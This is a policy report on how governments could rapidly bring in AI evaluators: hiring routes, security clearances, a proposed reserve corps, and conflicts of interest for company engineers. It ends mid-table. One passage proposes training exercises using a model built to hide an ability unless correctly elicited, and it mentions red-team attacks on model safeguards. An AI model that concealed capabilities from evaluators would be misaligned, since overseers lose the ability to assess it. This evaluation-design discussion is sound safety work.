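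Agencies generally have to pay Schedule A employees at federal rates and cannot share the cost with their regular employers, but OPM can add a category without waiting for Congress. During the coronavirus pandemic, it added one that let agencies hire people to work directly on the response for a year, with one possible one-year extension (Revolving Door Project, 2021). OPM could write a similar category for AI emergencies now, so that hiring officials would not have to compare five sets of rules when an emergency begins.

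| Route | Who can come | Main limit | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, research centres and certified nonprofits | Agreement with the employer, which can withdraw | Negotiable |
| Expert or consultant | Anyone | No work that regular staff do | Government, or nobody if the expert waives pay |
| Schedule A, critical need | Anyone | 60 days in any 12 months | Government |
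| Schedule A, faculty | University faculty | 130 working days a year | Government |
| Schedule A, consultation | Scientific and technical experts | Under 1,040 hours a year to stay on call indefinitely | Government |

### Special government employee status

Special government employee status changes which ethics rules apply to someone an agency appoints by another route. It is not itself a way of hiring, though people often describe it as one. Before the appointee starts, the agency must estimate in good faith that she will serve no more than 130 days in the next 365. If an emergency unexpectedly requires her to serve more than 130 days, she keeps the status until the 365 days end. An agency can give the status to any number of people.

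This status is attractive mainly because experts can collect their ordinary salaries for days on which the government also pays them. Regular federal employees generally may not accept outside pay for government work. An engineer at an AI company could therefore spend two weeks at CAISI without losing income, if her employer agreed to keep paying her. The status also relaxes the limits on outside fees for teaching, speaking and writing, which matters more to academics.

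This status does not exempt an outside expert from the criminal law against working on matters that affect her own or her employer's financial interests. Any unvested shares she holds count as a financial interest as soon as she receives them. Agency ethics officials still have to examine such holdings, so the status may make an expert more willing to serve but not available any sooner.

### Security clearances and unclassified testing

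A Secret clearance usually takes several months. Top Secret clearance with access to the most tightly controlled intelligence takes at least six months, and often a year or more, because investigators interview the applicant's relatives, friends, neighbours and colleagues. Illegal drug use in the previous year often disqualifies an applicant, even if the drug was marijuana and state law allows it. Experts told the Institute for Law & AI that agencies differ widely in how they treat older drug use. Some tolerate almost none, which could discourage good candidates in San Francisco from applying.

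The Code of Federal Regulations explicitly lets an agency use the quickest hiring route, a critical-need appointment, while it waits for someone's clearance. But the appointment can last at most 60 days, so it will probably end before the clearance arrives.

An interim clearance could let an expert start work several months sooner. The agency first checks her paperwork and, if it finds no problem, lets her begin while the full investigation continues. One person the institute interviewed said that the Defense Department had recently cut the wait for interim clearances to days or weeks. Other agencies use them less, and some restrict the holder so heavily that she can do little useful work.

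Even an evaluator who already has a clearance may have to wait. Agencies are supposed to accept one another's clearances, but a transfer can take weeks or months, even when the existing clearance is higher than the new job requires. Executive Order 14409 puts the NSA's director in charge of deciding which models cross the hacking threshold, so if CAISI had cleared evaluators through the Commerce Department, the NSA might not accept those clearances in time. The two agencies would need to agree on how to transfer clearances before an emergency.

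Clearing people in advance costs little compared with employing them. A first Top Secret clearance costs the agency a little over $5,000, or more for priority processing. Fifty would cost at least $250,000, or 2.5 percent of CAISI's $10 million allocation. The agency would also have to keep the clearances active, because a contractor's employee who has had no access to classified information for more than 24 months needs a new clearance.

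Non-citizens cannot get a US security clearance, though some can receive limited access to classified information by other means. This excludes many promising candidates, since non-citizens earned 59 percent of the AI-related doctorates that US institutions awarded in 2022. Schedule A lets agencies appoint non-citizens when no qualified citizen is available, usually with OPM's prior approval. These appointees could do unclassified work, unless the government imposed an export control like the one on Anthropic's models in June.

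Much of a rapid assessment requires no classified information, so evaluators without clearances can do it. They can run published or privately held tests, attack a model's safeguards, run it on a simulated company network, and compare it with older models. The June comparison of Fable with weaker models was this kind of work. A developer will want a confidentiality agreement for an unreleased model, but an evaluator can sign one in an afternoon.

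Governments need cleared staff to run the classified hacking test under the executive order, to test models against real defence systems, to address most serious questions about nuclear weapons, and to compare a model's abilities with what intelligence agencies know about a hostile state's. Unclassified work can also become classified partway through. If an uncleared evaluator gets a model to write a working attack on a power grid, officials may classify the result and exclude her from the next meeting about it. Each uncleared group should therefore have a cleared colleague who has followed its work from the start and can explain it if the group's members are excluded.

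### Three people needed on a Monday

Suppose CAISI learns on a Monday that a company's new model is alarmingly good at hacking. The center wants to bring in three people for four weeks: an evaluator from a nonprofit, an engineer from a rival AI company, and a professor of computer security. All are US citizens, and none has a security clearance.

The nonprofit evaluator's natural route is an Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignment, but if nothing has been prepared, her employer has no certification or agreement, so a critical-need appointment would be faster. The engineer can't use that act, and an expert appointment is doubtful because experts are barred from doing regular employees' work. CAISI would therefore use a critical-need appointment for her too, and would give her special government employee status so that her salary could continue. The professor can come under the faculty category.

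Their legal routes are fairly quick, but all three then face the same delays. Hiring officials must complete the appointments, and ethics officials must review each person's finances. The engineer's review takes longest because her shares might rise if the government restricted a competitor's model. Setting up accounts, computers and building passes normally takes a few weeks. An optimistic guess is that the three could begin unclassified tests in the second week if officials hurried every step and lent them computers that were already set up. They would not see classified material for months unless CAISI obtained interim clearances.

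Suppose CAISI had appointed and cleared all three the year before and kept them on call. It would have certified the nonprofit and signed an intermittent assignment for the evaluator. The engineer would hold a Schedule A consultation appointment, because a critical-need appointment expires too soon for standby. The professor's faculty appointment would let her work when called, within her yearly limit. On Monday, CAISI would ask each person about new financial interests and confirm with their employers that they could leave, and all three could start on Tuesday.

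| Person | Route with no preparation | Route prepared in advance | What could still delay a prepared start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit evaluator | Schedule A, critical need | Intergovernmental Personnel Act, on call | The nonprofit withdraws her |
| Company engineer | Schedule A, critical need | Schedule A, consultation | A financial stake in the outcome |
| Professor | Schedule A, faculty | Schedule A, faculty, on call | Teaching, or research funded by the developer |

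Preparation saves less time if the emergency is one CAISI did not expect. If it had prepared three hacking specialists and the new model proved alarming in biology, the first column would apply again to the people who had to judge the results. The company engineer is the least certain of the three in either case. Nobody can rule out a conflict of interest before knowing whose model will cause the alarm, so CAISI would need engineers from several companies on call to be reasonably sure of having one it could use.

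In December 2025, CAISI began collecting names through a form for people interested in joining as employees or guest researchers, or in working with it through nonprofits (NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*). CAISI asked for AI engineers, hacking and biosecurity experts, and measurement specialists. The page does not mention emergencies, but CAISI could ask the strongest respondents whether they would accept an on-call appointment.

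### Changes and proposals in 2026

The main US rules have changed little since the Institute for Law & AI described them in November 2025. OPM amended the Schedule A regulations in February 2026, mostly to accommodate a new category of policy jobs. The July text still allows critical-need, faculty and consultation appointments, with the same limits. As of June, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act regulations still did not cover companies.

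In December 2025 OPM announced the US Tech Force, which is to bring in cohorts of 1,000 technologists for one or two years. It received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood, March 2026), a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration. Terms that long don't suit a surge, but people who complete them would know how agencies work and might agree to stay on call.

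The same brief suggests that Congress create a "Highly Qualified AI Experts" programme. Agency heads or their chief AI officers could each hire up to 20 experts outside the usual federal hiring rules and pay them more than colleagues in comparable jobs. The programme would be modelled on a 2003 Pentagon authority for "Highly Qualified Experts". As of March this was an idea for legislation, and the brief gives it only a paragraph.

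Twenty more experts would have nearly doubled CAISI's late-2025 staff. The programme would also let company engineers join without relying on a 60-day limit or a definition of what regular employees do. But its main benefit is pay, which matters less to someone who comes for two weeks and can keep her salary. It would not shorten the delays over clearances and conflicts of interest. For a surge, an OPM category for AI emergencies would achieve most of the same things without legislation.

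The case for higher pay is also less clear than the brief implies. The brief puts the top of the general federal pay scale at $195,200 in 2025, or $250,600 with bonuses and awards. UK AISI recruited a much larger team than CAISI's with a top salary close to the lower figure. The US government certainly loses some candidates because of low pay, but it probably loses more because of CAISI's small budget and slow hiring.

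### British and EU rules

Like American law, Britain's Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to choose civil servants on merit after fair and open competition, but it lets the Civil Service Commission make exceptions. Under the Commission's Recruitment Principles, a department can appoint someone temporarily without a competition, for up to two years. It can also take people on secondment, which lets them work for the department while keeping their jobs elsewhere.

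Both exceptions are simpler than their American equivalents. A British department can borrow an engineer from a company as easily as a researcher from a university, and she can do the same work as permanent staff. Two years is also far longer than 60 days. If UK AISI needed the same three people on a Monday, it could give them all temporary appointments, or second them if their employers agreed to terms. It would still have to examine their conflicts of interest, probably more carefully than an American agency would, because the British rules exclude so few people at the outset.

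Vetting is the slower part in Britain too, but it excludes different people. Applicants normally need to have lived in Britain for about five years to get Security Check, the usual clearance for access to secret material, and about ten to get Developed Vetting, the higher level. A foreign researcher who has lived in London for years may therefore get a clearance she could not get in Washington, though some posts are open only to British nationals. A British engineer who has spent the past decade in San Francisco may have difficulty getting cleared.

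The EU's closest equivalent to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act is its system of seconded national experts, whom member states' governments and other public bodies lend to EU institutions. The European Commission's rules, set out in a 2008 decision, apply to the AI Office because it is part of the Commission. The home employer keeps paying the expert's salary, and the Commission adds an allowance. Universities and non-profit research organisations can lend people with special permission, but ordinary companies cannot.

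These rules are stricter than the American ones in two respects. The expert must have worked for their employer for at least 12 months, compared with 90 days in the United States, and a secondment must last at least six months. The six-month minimum makes sense for an institution that wants national officials to learn how it works, but it is badly suited to a capability jump. If France or Germany wanted to lend the AI Office its best evaluator for two weeks, it would need another legal basis.

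## The proposed US National AI Reserve Corps and earlier technical reserves

An agency that prepares three people for an emergency has to find, appoint and clear them itself, and another agency may be preparing the same three. A reserve corps would do this work once for the whole government. Its members would have other jobs, but the government would vet and train them in advance and could call them into service. The Institute for Law & AI and its partners made the most detailed American proposal, a National AI Reserve Corps, in the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity*. They recommended six measures in November 2025 and thought only the corps might be enough by itself.

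### How the corps would work

Members would include independent researchers and people from AI companies, universities, federally funded research centres and nonprofits. They would remain civilians, unlike the technology executives whom the Army commissioned as reserve officers in 2025. A programme office inside a federal agency, perhaps under a National AI Incident Coordinator, would recruit people for particular skills, sponsor their clearances as soon as it had chosen them, and handle the ethics rules. The proposal doesn't specify the size of the corps.

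Reservists would be special government employees, so they could serve up to 130 days a year and keep drawing their ordinary salaries. On duty they would earn roughly federal rates, though Congress could approve higher pay or a capped stipend. The proposal calls for employers to make up the difference, including by letting shares continue to vest. This keeps the corps cheap, but an engineer whose company pays most of her wages while she tests a rival's model has a conflict of interest even apart from any shares she holds.

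Reservists would also get job protection like that of military reservists, whose employers must give them leave and take them back afterwards. Congress set a civilian precedent in 2022 by extending that protection to the Federal Emergency Management Agency's part-time disaster workers. Employers would get benefits such as better relations with the government, staff with security clearances, public recognition and possibly tax relief.

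Former officials warned the researchers that civilian reserves are especially prone to poor coordination. Members come from different institutions, have rarely worked together, and may not know who is in charge. The proposal therefore suggests exercises, perhaps twice a year, in which reservists and agencies work through a technical simulation and discuss what went wrong. Organisers could hold them alongside the big AI conferences, which many members would attend anyway.

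The proposal is vaguest about activation. The programme office would handle agencies' requests together with the National Security Council and the White House science office, but Congress would still have to write the rules for calling people up. Those rules matter for a capability jump because the government may need evaluators before any attack or accident has occurred. If the law required a declared emergency, the government might not be able to call them up until the new capability had already proved dangerous.

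OPM could probably create a corps faster than Congress could, by adding a Schedule A category. The proposal still favors legislation because only Congress can relax the pay limits, and Congress would have to fund the corps either way. The proposal compares four options for where to house the corps but doesn't choose one.

| Home | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Prestige, and experience of hosting technical teams | Few operational staff, and exposed to each president's priorities |
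| Department of Energy | Many scientists, and long experience with research centres and industry | Emergency response is not its main job |
| Department of Homeland Security | Emergency powers, experience with surges, and contacts in essential industries | Busy with other priorities, and unpopular with some AI researchers |
| NIST | CAISI knows the technology and the people | Small budget, heavy workload and little experience of crises |

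NIST seems the best of the four for a rapid assessment. A reservist who reported to the Energy Department would still need the test software from NIST's CAISI and someone who knew how it worked. But CAISI is too small to process dozens of clearances as well. Another agency could handle the paperwork while CAISI chose and trained the members.

### Rival designs, and what exists in December 2026

Mahmood, in the America First Policy Institute's brief *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, proposes a Tech Force Reserve. Its members would have the same legal status and 130-day limit, but they would help the Pentagon adopt AI, working part-time on a regular basis alongside their private careers. Congress could authorise $100 million for their pay and clearances. The Pentagon could also start a smaller pilot under existing law.

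That $100 million budget would pay for nearly 1,200 people working the maximum of 130 days, at about $625 a day (roughly $81,000 per person) plus about $5,000 each for a Top Secret clearance. By contrast, an emergency reserve of 50 people who trained for 10 days and served for 20 would cost about $1.2 million in its first year, including clearances. Five staff to run it, at IFP's rate of $350,000 each, would add $1.75 million. The total of about $2.9 million is small by federal standards, but it is almost 30 percent of CAISI's $10 million.

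A Tech Force Reserve could still help with a surge, because its members would already have badges, computers and clearances. But the Pentagon would have picked them to use AI tools, and few of them could lead elicitation.

The administration has ordered work on a third version. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave OPM 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. Under that wording, OPM could have met the 3 October deadline with only a preliminary step, such as holding a meeting. The memorandum sets no size, pay rate or budget for the reserve, and no rule for calling people up.

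The memorandum requires OPM to design the reserve of AI experts in coordination with the Secretary of Homeland Security and to consult the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence agencies and several White House officials. The list omits the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, the government's main AI evaluation body. OPM may consult Commerce anyway, but the memorandum doesn't require it to. Homeland Security's prominent role is also unfortunate, because some researchers at the leading companies are uneasy about working for it.

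Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls the Strategic Reserve "novel and untested" and predicts problems with clearances, private-sector pay and intellectual property. Intellectual property gets less attention than the other two. An engineer who tests a rival's unreleased model learns things her employer would want to know, so the rival may refuse to give her access.

In the Washington Examiner op-ed *Will Trump's AI talent reserve succeed where the last one stalled?*, Siskind (2026) compares the present with 1957, when the Soviet launch of Sputnik pushed the US government to identify, recruit and educate a new generation of specialists. The comparison is a better argument for spending on education than for a reserve, because educating a generation takes many years and a reserve can only call on people who already have the skills.

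In *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation makes the more practical criticism that the Strategic Reserve has no appropriation and no basis in law that would survive a change of administration. The group wants Congress to write a reserve of cleared AI experts into the annual defence bill. House drafts of the 2027 bill included two related pilots, one to bring the US Tech Force into the Pentagon and one to recruit quickly in critical technologies, but neither is a reserve.

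As of December 2026, there seems to be no public record that the Strategic Reserve has any members, a budget or an office. The US Tech Force, which OPM also runs, is much further along. It had hired about 500 engineers by mid-November, according to *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026). That is half the number planned for a single cohort, and these engineers work for the government full time. If OPM asked them to stay on call when their terms ended, it would have the beginnings of a reserve by about 2028.

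### Earlier reserves

The Strategic Reserve has a precedent in the National Defense Executive Reserve, which President Eisenhower created in 1956. Agencies recruited business executives, who kept their jobs, and trained them to fill government posts if the country had to mobilise its economy for war. No such war came, and the government seems never to have called up the reserve as a whole. Agencies largely let their units lapse after the Cold War, but the legal authority survives. Under the current executive order, from 2012, an agency can activate its unit only after the Secretary of Homeland Security determines in writing that an emergency affecting the national defence exists.

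This history offers little evidence of how fast a reserve can respond, but it shows how one fades. The executives had nothing to do between wars, so nobody outside the programme would have noticed when it stopped. Their knowledge of how to run a railway or a steel plant stayed useful for years, but an AI reserve neglected in the same way would lose its value much sooner.

Michigan founded its Cyber Civilian Corps in 2013, recruiting volunteer security specialists to help after serious cyberattacks. At first, the state could send them only if the governor declared a state of emergency. That never happened in the early years, so the volunteers trained but were not sent out. A 2017 law allowed the state to send them to local governments and other organisations without a declaration, and protected them from liability. The corps has remained small, with roughly a hundred members at most.

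Federal attempts have produced less. In 2021 Senators Jacky Rosen, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, proposed a Civilian Cybersecurity Reserve. Their bill would have let CISA appoint up to 30 people at a time, for up to six months each. Despite the proposal's small size and bipartisan support, no federal reserve of this kind seems to have responded to an emergency since.

Estonia has the most encouraging record. In 2007 cyberattacks hit its government, banks and news sites, and specialists from private companies helped fend them off through informal contacts. In 2011 the government organised such volunteers into a Cyber Defence Unit inside the Defence League, the country's voluntary defence organisation. The unit has lasted about 15 years. It has probably never had more than a few hundred members, but they train regularly, join large international exercises, and can help civilian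 authorities.

Two of Estonia's advantages would be hard for the United States to copy. The cyber unit's founding members had already worked together in a real emergency, and many security specialists know one another in such a small country. A third advantage, easier to copy, is that the unit belongs to the Defence League, which has buildings, a budget and plenty of other work, so the unit does not have to justify a whole organisation by itself. An AI reserve inside CAISI would be in a similar position if CAISI's own future were secure.

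There seem to be no published figures on how quickly members of any of these reserves report for duty. Any promise that an AI reserve would assemble within days is therefore based on a plan, possibly a good one, rather than on past response times.

### One activation, from Monday to Thursday

Suppose a reserve has 60 members, all with appointments, clearances and government computers. On a Monday morning, a developer tells CAISI that an unreleased model is unexpectedly good at planning dangerous work with viruses. CAISI wants 12 people: two to lead elicitation, six to run tests, and four biologists to judge the results.

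Somebody first has to approve the call-up, which could take all of Monday if several agencies and the White House must confer. The messages can go out before noon if a written rule lets CAISI's head summon as many as 15 people for a week without asking anyone.

Perhaps 40 of the 60 answer that afternoon. Eight of those work for the developer or hold its shares, and another 12 cannot get away, which leaves 20. These numbers are illustrative, but with losses like these a reserve would need to be several times larger than the team it has to supply. The 20 might include many test engineers but only one elicitation lead, in which case a CAISI employee would have to fill the second lead's role.

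On Tuesday, the 12 evaluators sign the developer's confidentiality agreement and CAISI's staff brief them. The test engineers repeat the developer's experiment on a frozen version of the model and on older models for comparison. Meanwhile, the elicitation leads try techniques that the developer did not use, and the biologists review the model's outputs. By Thursday evening, CAISI could tell ministers or the president's staff whether the finding is real, how far the model exceeds its predecessors on that test, and what nobody has yet tried. It could not rule out other dangerous abilities.

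| Step | Without a reserve | With a reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Approval to call people | Hours or days | The same, unless a rule already settles it |
| Finding suitable people | Days | About an hour |
| Appointment and equipment | A week or more, if everyone hurries | Done beforehand |
| Clearance | Months | Done beforehand |
| Conflict-of-interest check | Days | Hours, to update an earlier check |
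| Employer's consent | Days, with many refusals | About a day, with fewer refusals |
| Access to the model | Days, unless arranged earlier | The same |
| First usable result | Two or three days after starting | Two or three days after starting |

Without a reserve, the same people could begin unclassified tests in the second week at best, so the reserve saves about a week on that work and months on anything classified. It does not speed up approval from the developer, whose lawyers may still take until Friday to agree that outsiders can use the model.

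### Stale skills, reluctant employers and idle members

An evaluator's experience goes out of date within months. This is less of a problem for reservists than for former officials, because reservists work with current models in their ordinary jobs, at no cost to the government. The membership list is likely to become outdated before the members' skills do. Someone who led elicitation when she joined may be managing a department two years later, and nobody will have updated her entry.

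Rotating the membership would help keep skills current, but if members serve for two years and a Top Secret clearance takes one, only about half of the reserve is cleared at any time. Four-year terms would raise that to three quarters but give skills twice as long to fade. Starting each person's clearance a year before their term begins would solve this problem. A reserve of 60 that replaced half its members annually would need 30 new clearances a year, at a cost of about $150,000. Members who still did hands-on work with new models could stay on.

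Exercises can show which reservists still have the skill. Researchers know how to train a model to hide an ability unless someone elicits it in the right way. Organisers could give reservists such a model, built on a recent release, and see who finds the ability and how long it takes. This is more informative than a list of past jobs. It would also give reservists practice at recording what they failed to find.

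The objection that employers will keep their best people during a crisis is harder to answer. Legal job protection stops a company from dismissing a reservist who goes, but she may still stay if leaving would let down her colleagues or mean losing a promotion. The problem is reduced somewhat because the company in the greatest turmoil will usually be the one whose model caused the alarm, and its staff have a conflict of interest anyway. Engineers at rival companies may be easier to borrow, if the developer of the alarming model will accept them. Independent evaluators are the greater concern, because many others also have a claim on their time.

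The funding for a reserve that is never called up is also easy to cut, as the executive reserve's decline suggests, and a new administration may dislike its predecessor's programmes. The Biden administration recruited more than 200 AI specialists into government in its last 18 months, Bennett reported in Time's *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*, but most of them had left by spring 2025. Reservists cost far less than those employees, so they would be a less tempting target for cuts, but they would also have less reason to fight for the programme because they all have other jobs.

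Regular use is probably the best way to keep a reserve ready. CAISI could call in four or five members for a week whenever a major model came out, which would help its permanent staff and keep the reservists familiar with the software. The Tech Force Reserve goes furthest in this direction, since its members would work for the government throughout the year. However, they might be in the middle of another project when an emergency began, with few of their 130 days left. Each routine call also makes an employer less willing to release a member, so CAISI would do better to spread the calls across the membership than to keep calling the same people.

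At least one exercise a year should come without warning. The programme office would count how many members answered within four hours, how many had a new conflict of interest, and how many could have started the next morning. After two or three of these exercises, officials would know whether a list of 60 members would yield 20 available people or five, and a budget committee would have results to review as well as the list.

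## Staff lent by AI companies and the conflicts of interest they bring

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead CAISI. He had been a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, both of which build the kind of model CAISI tests. Few officials have worked on such models. The White House removed him four days into the job. Engineers borrowed from AI companies in an emergency would have similar backgrounds, and most would still be on a company's payroll.

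### The removal of Collin Burns

The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic when Burns arrived. Ma (2026) reported that in late February President Trump announced he would shut the company out of the federal government because it would not compromise on how the military could use its technology.

Accounts of what happened to Burns differ. In the Commerce Department's version, reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), the department picked Chris Fall while Burns was still being onboarded. The only explanation an official gave was that the department had decided to move in a different direction. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that Burns was removed after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer also attributes the removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward the company.

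The accounts are easy to reconcile on timing, since a director is usually still completing paperwork in his first week, but they differ over who made the decision and why. The department gave no reason, so hostility to Anthropic is the best explanation available, though it rests on unnamed sources. Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned after three months.

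Neither Mitchell nor Transformer mentions any shares Burns held, a plan to sell them, or a promise to withdraw from matters in which he had a conflict of interest. Ordinary ethics rules would have required him to sell any Anthropic shares or stay out of decisions that affected their value. A separate impartiality rule would normally have kept him out of matters involving Anthropic for a year after he left the company, unless the department authorised him to take part. That would have been a handicap, because Anthropic had just announced Mythos Preview, the most alarming model of the year. The department could have objected to Burns on those grounds, but no one reported that as the reason.

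Ethics officials can value an evaluator's shares in an AI company, and her financial conflict ends once she sells them and cuts her other ties to the company. Those steps can't remove political distrust of the company, which can extend to people who used to work there. Albergotti (2026) reports in *View* that in March Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, said he did not trust Anthropic's models for weapons design because of a bias that he traced to "their constitution, their culture, their people".

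Political distrust can also end suddenly. Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026) reported that by 29 April the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies use Anthropic's models again. After the June dispute over Fable, the Commerce Secretary said, "We trust Anthropic", in an interview covered in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), published on 2 September. He explained that the company had done what the administration asked. Burns might have kept the job if he had been appointed five months later.

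The administration does not object to company ties in general. In November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the software company Palantir, to head CISA, according to CyberScoop's *Trump picks Palantir’s LoSapio to head CISA*. Palantir works for the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, so LoSapio's potential financial conflict is at least as direct as Burns's was. The Senate can ask how he plans to deal with it.

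A reserve of evaluators could run into the same trouble. Ethics officials might approve an engineer months in advance, and the White House might then reject her on the day she is needed because it has fallen out with her employer. Asking the White House to review the names earlier would avoid the surprise, but it would also let politicians choose who tests the companies they dislike. Having people from several companies on call is probably safer.

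### Technology executives as Army officers

The US Army has gone much further in welcoming people with company ties. In June 2025 it created Detachment 201, a part-time reserve unit, and made four technology executives lieutenant colonels: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, who had left OpenAI and was advising another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. Three more joined a year later, from Cloudflare, the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures, and Reddit.

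The Army wanted the tech executives as senior advisers. A spokesman quoted in Breaking Defense's *Palantir, Meta, OpenAI execs to commission into Army reserve, form ‘Detachment 201’* (2025) expected them to work on broad subjects, such as recruiting and training technical people, rather than on large purchases. According to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026), in the first year they advised on munitions supply chains, investment in the Army's own factories, autonomous systems and defence against drones.

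The officers may keep their civilian careers, and some have large financial interests. Sankar sold about $368 million of Palantir stock in 2024. The Next Web reports that the members' companies hold billions of dollars in defence contracts. When Bosworth joined, Meta and the weapons company Anduril were competing as partners to build the Army's next headset display.

Critics focused on these interests. DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) reports that Military.com spoke to nearly two dozen people after the first commissioning ceremony. Some officials were excited by the idea, but people also worried about executives advising a customer of their own companies. An Army spokesman replied that the executives would not make purchasing decisions. This was a weak answer, because an adviser can help his company without choosing a supplier, simply by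 persuading a general that the Army needs the kind of product it sells.

The Army gave a better answer in June 2026, when its spokesman told DefenseScoop that the officers must withdraw from any matter affecting their financial interests, disclose their finances confidentially, and take ethics training every year. Lawyers review each task, and the officers may not help select suppliers. It isn't clear whether the Army had tightened its rules or only explained them more fully.

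These safeguards can keep recruits from working on the subject they know best. The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, said that Sankar, the technology chief of a leading AI contractor, could not deal with AI programmes as a reservist but had been very helpful on managing talent. That help may still be worthwhile for an organisation as large as the Army, but CAISI would want an engineer for her knowledge of AI models and would gain little from her views on recruitment.

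Detachment 201 also brings in officers too slowly to be a model for emergencies. The Army says it has cut the time required from more than 18 months to about six. Its practice of reviewing each task for conflicts of interest could work in an emergency, though, because an evaluator would typically have only one task. If her financial disclosure were up to date, a lawyer could probably review it in a day.

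### What US law forbids

The main American rule is a criminal statute, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code. It prohibits a federal employee from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect her financial interests. Advice and recommendations can count as taking part, so an evaluator cannot avoid the rule by leaving the final decision to someone else. Breaking it can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years for a wilful violation.

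The Institute for Law & AI explains that the law counts the employee's own financial interests and also those of her spouse, any outside organisation that employs her, and any organisation with which she is negotiating for a job. An independent researcher who is discussing a job at OpenAI therefore has a conflict of interest over OpenAI's models, even if OpenAI has never paid her.

Much of the pay at AI companies is in shares that vest, meaning the employee fully owns them only after staying for a set time. Section 208 also covers unvested shares, which makes sense because someone who expects to own shares next year already cares about their value.

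Temporary staff are not exempt from Section 208, the US federal conflict-of-interest law, even if they are special government employees. The law generally does not apply to independent contractors, so agencies have to control contractors' conflicts mainly through the contract.

An agency can waive the conflict-of-interest prohibition in writing if it decides that the financial interest is too small to affect the integrity of the employee's work. The test is more lenient for temporary employees who sit on a federal advisory committee, because the agency may weigh its need for the person against the conflict. A standing exemption covers small holdings of publicly traded shares, but not shares in private companies.

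Another section of the same title limits what she may do after she leaves. If she worked substantially on a matter involving a particular company, she may never represent anyone before the government on that matter. An engineer who assessed a model for CAISI could not later speak for her employer in a dispute about the assessment, even if she understood it better than any of her colleagues. The Institute for Law & AI notes that lawyers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology read the rule more broadly, as barring returning staff from any involvement in the same matter.

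### One engineer and two models

Suppose an engineer at a leading AI company has unvested shares worth $2 million. CAISI asks her to spend ten working days assessing her employer's new model. A month later, it asks her to do the same for a rival's model. The government would pay her about $625 a day, or $6,250 for each assessment.

The table assumes that restricting her employer's model would lower her shares' value by 5 percent and that restricting the rival's model would raise it by 2 percent. Both percentages are invented.

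| | Her employer's model | The rival's model |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on her shares if the government restricts the model | Loses $100,000 | Gains $40,000 |
| Likely bias | Stops looking for dangerous abilities too early | Keeps looking until something turns up |
| Mistake this would encourage | Missing a real danger | Restricting a model needlessly |

The amounts are 16 times and about 6 times what she would earn from the government. This can matter even if she is honest. Elicitation is open-ended, so at any point she could reasonably decide either that she had tried enough or that one more technique was worth trying. A slight preference for one result could influence many of these decisions without her noticing.

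Section 208 would almost certainly bar an employee lent by an AI company from assessing that company's model without a waiver. Giving up her shares would not help, because the company's interests would still count as hers while she remained its employee. Divestment alone can solve the problem for someone who has left the company.

The rival's model is a harder legal question, because the government's lawyers would have to decide whether restricting it would affect her employer directly and predictably. This seems likely if the two companies are among a handful selling similar systems to the same customers. If the rival were a small firm with a specialised model for designing proteins, her employer might gain nothing from the restriction.

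Her incentives could also be more mixed than the table shows. News that a model is dangerously capable may attract customers and investors, so an alarming report could raise her employer's value if no restriction followed. Some staff also care more about the danger than about the money. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the safety of AI, two months before any of his equity would have vested. He told Axios (*Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from inflating the company's valuation. Giving up the equity makes him more believable on this point, but he also holds a strong and very public opinion about whether such systems are dangerous. A government choosing evaluators should ask about their opinions on AI risk as well as their shareholdings.

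### The case for using company staff, and the case against

The developer's own engineers know things about a new model that outsiders would need weeks to learn, such as roughly what it learned in training, which tools improve its performance, and which of its odd results are only errors in the testing software. They can also produce a version without safeguards. Anthropic sent several such specialists to the talks over Fable in June. One of them, Logan Graham, had once advised the British prime minister on AI and science policy (Willison, 2026). Commerce Department teams led the technical discussions, and the NSA, the White House science office and the Treasury's chief information officer also took part, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Officials could question the people who had built the safeguards, which is much faster than working out how the safeguards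 function from the outside.

An Army spokesman offered a more general defence in 2025, telling Breaking Defense that the country had repeatedly brought in top talent from outside when it needed to, though mostly in wartime. Excluding everyone with a stake would leave the government with only people who had never worked on the most advanced models or had not done so for years.

The opposing argument is that a company's involvement can discredit even a correct finding. Amazon's report on Fable is a good example. Amazon develops its own AI models, which might benefit from a restriction on Fable, so critics could call the report self-interested. The report's defenders could reply that a restriction would also hurt Amazon's large investment in Anthropic. The reporter Amrith Ramkumar told PBS that many security experts who had seen the report considered the government's response an overreaction,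 which suggests that Katie Moussouris was not its only outside reader.

Anyone with the report and the weaker models could still test the competing claims by repeating Anthropic's comparison. Company staff therefore pose the least risk when they produce evidence that others can reproduce within a day, such as a working attack. The risk is greatest when the conclusion depends on their judgement, especially when they report that they tried hard and the model failed. They should help run the tests, but people with no stake in the results should write the conclusions.

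### How quickly each remedy works

Governments can reduce these conflicts in several ways. The times in this table are estimates and assume that the engineer has already disclosed her finances.

| Remedy | Time needed | Expertise lost | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
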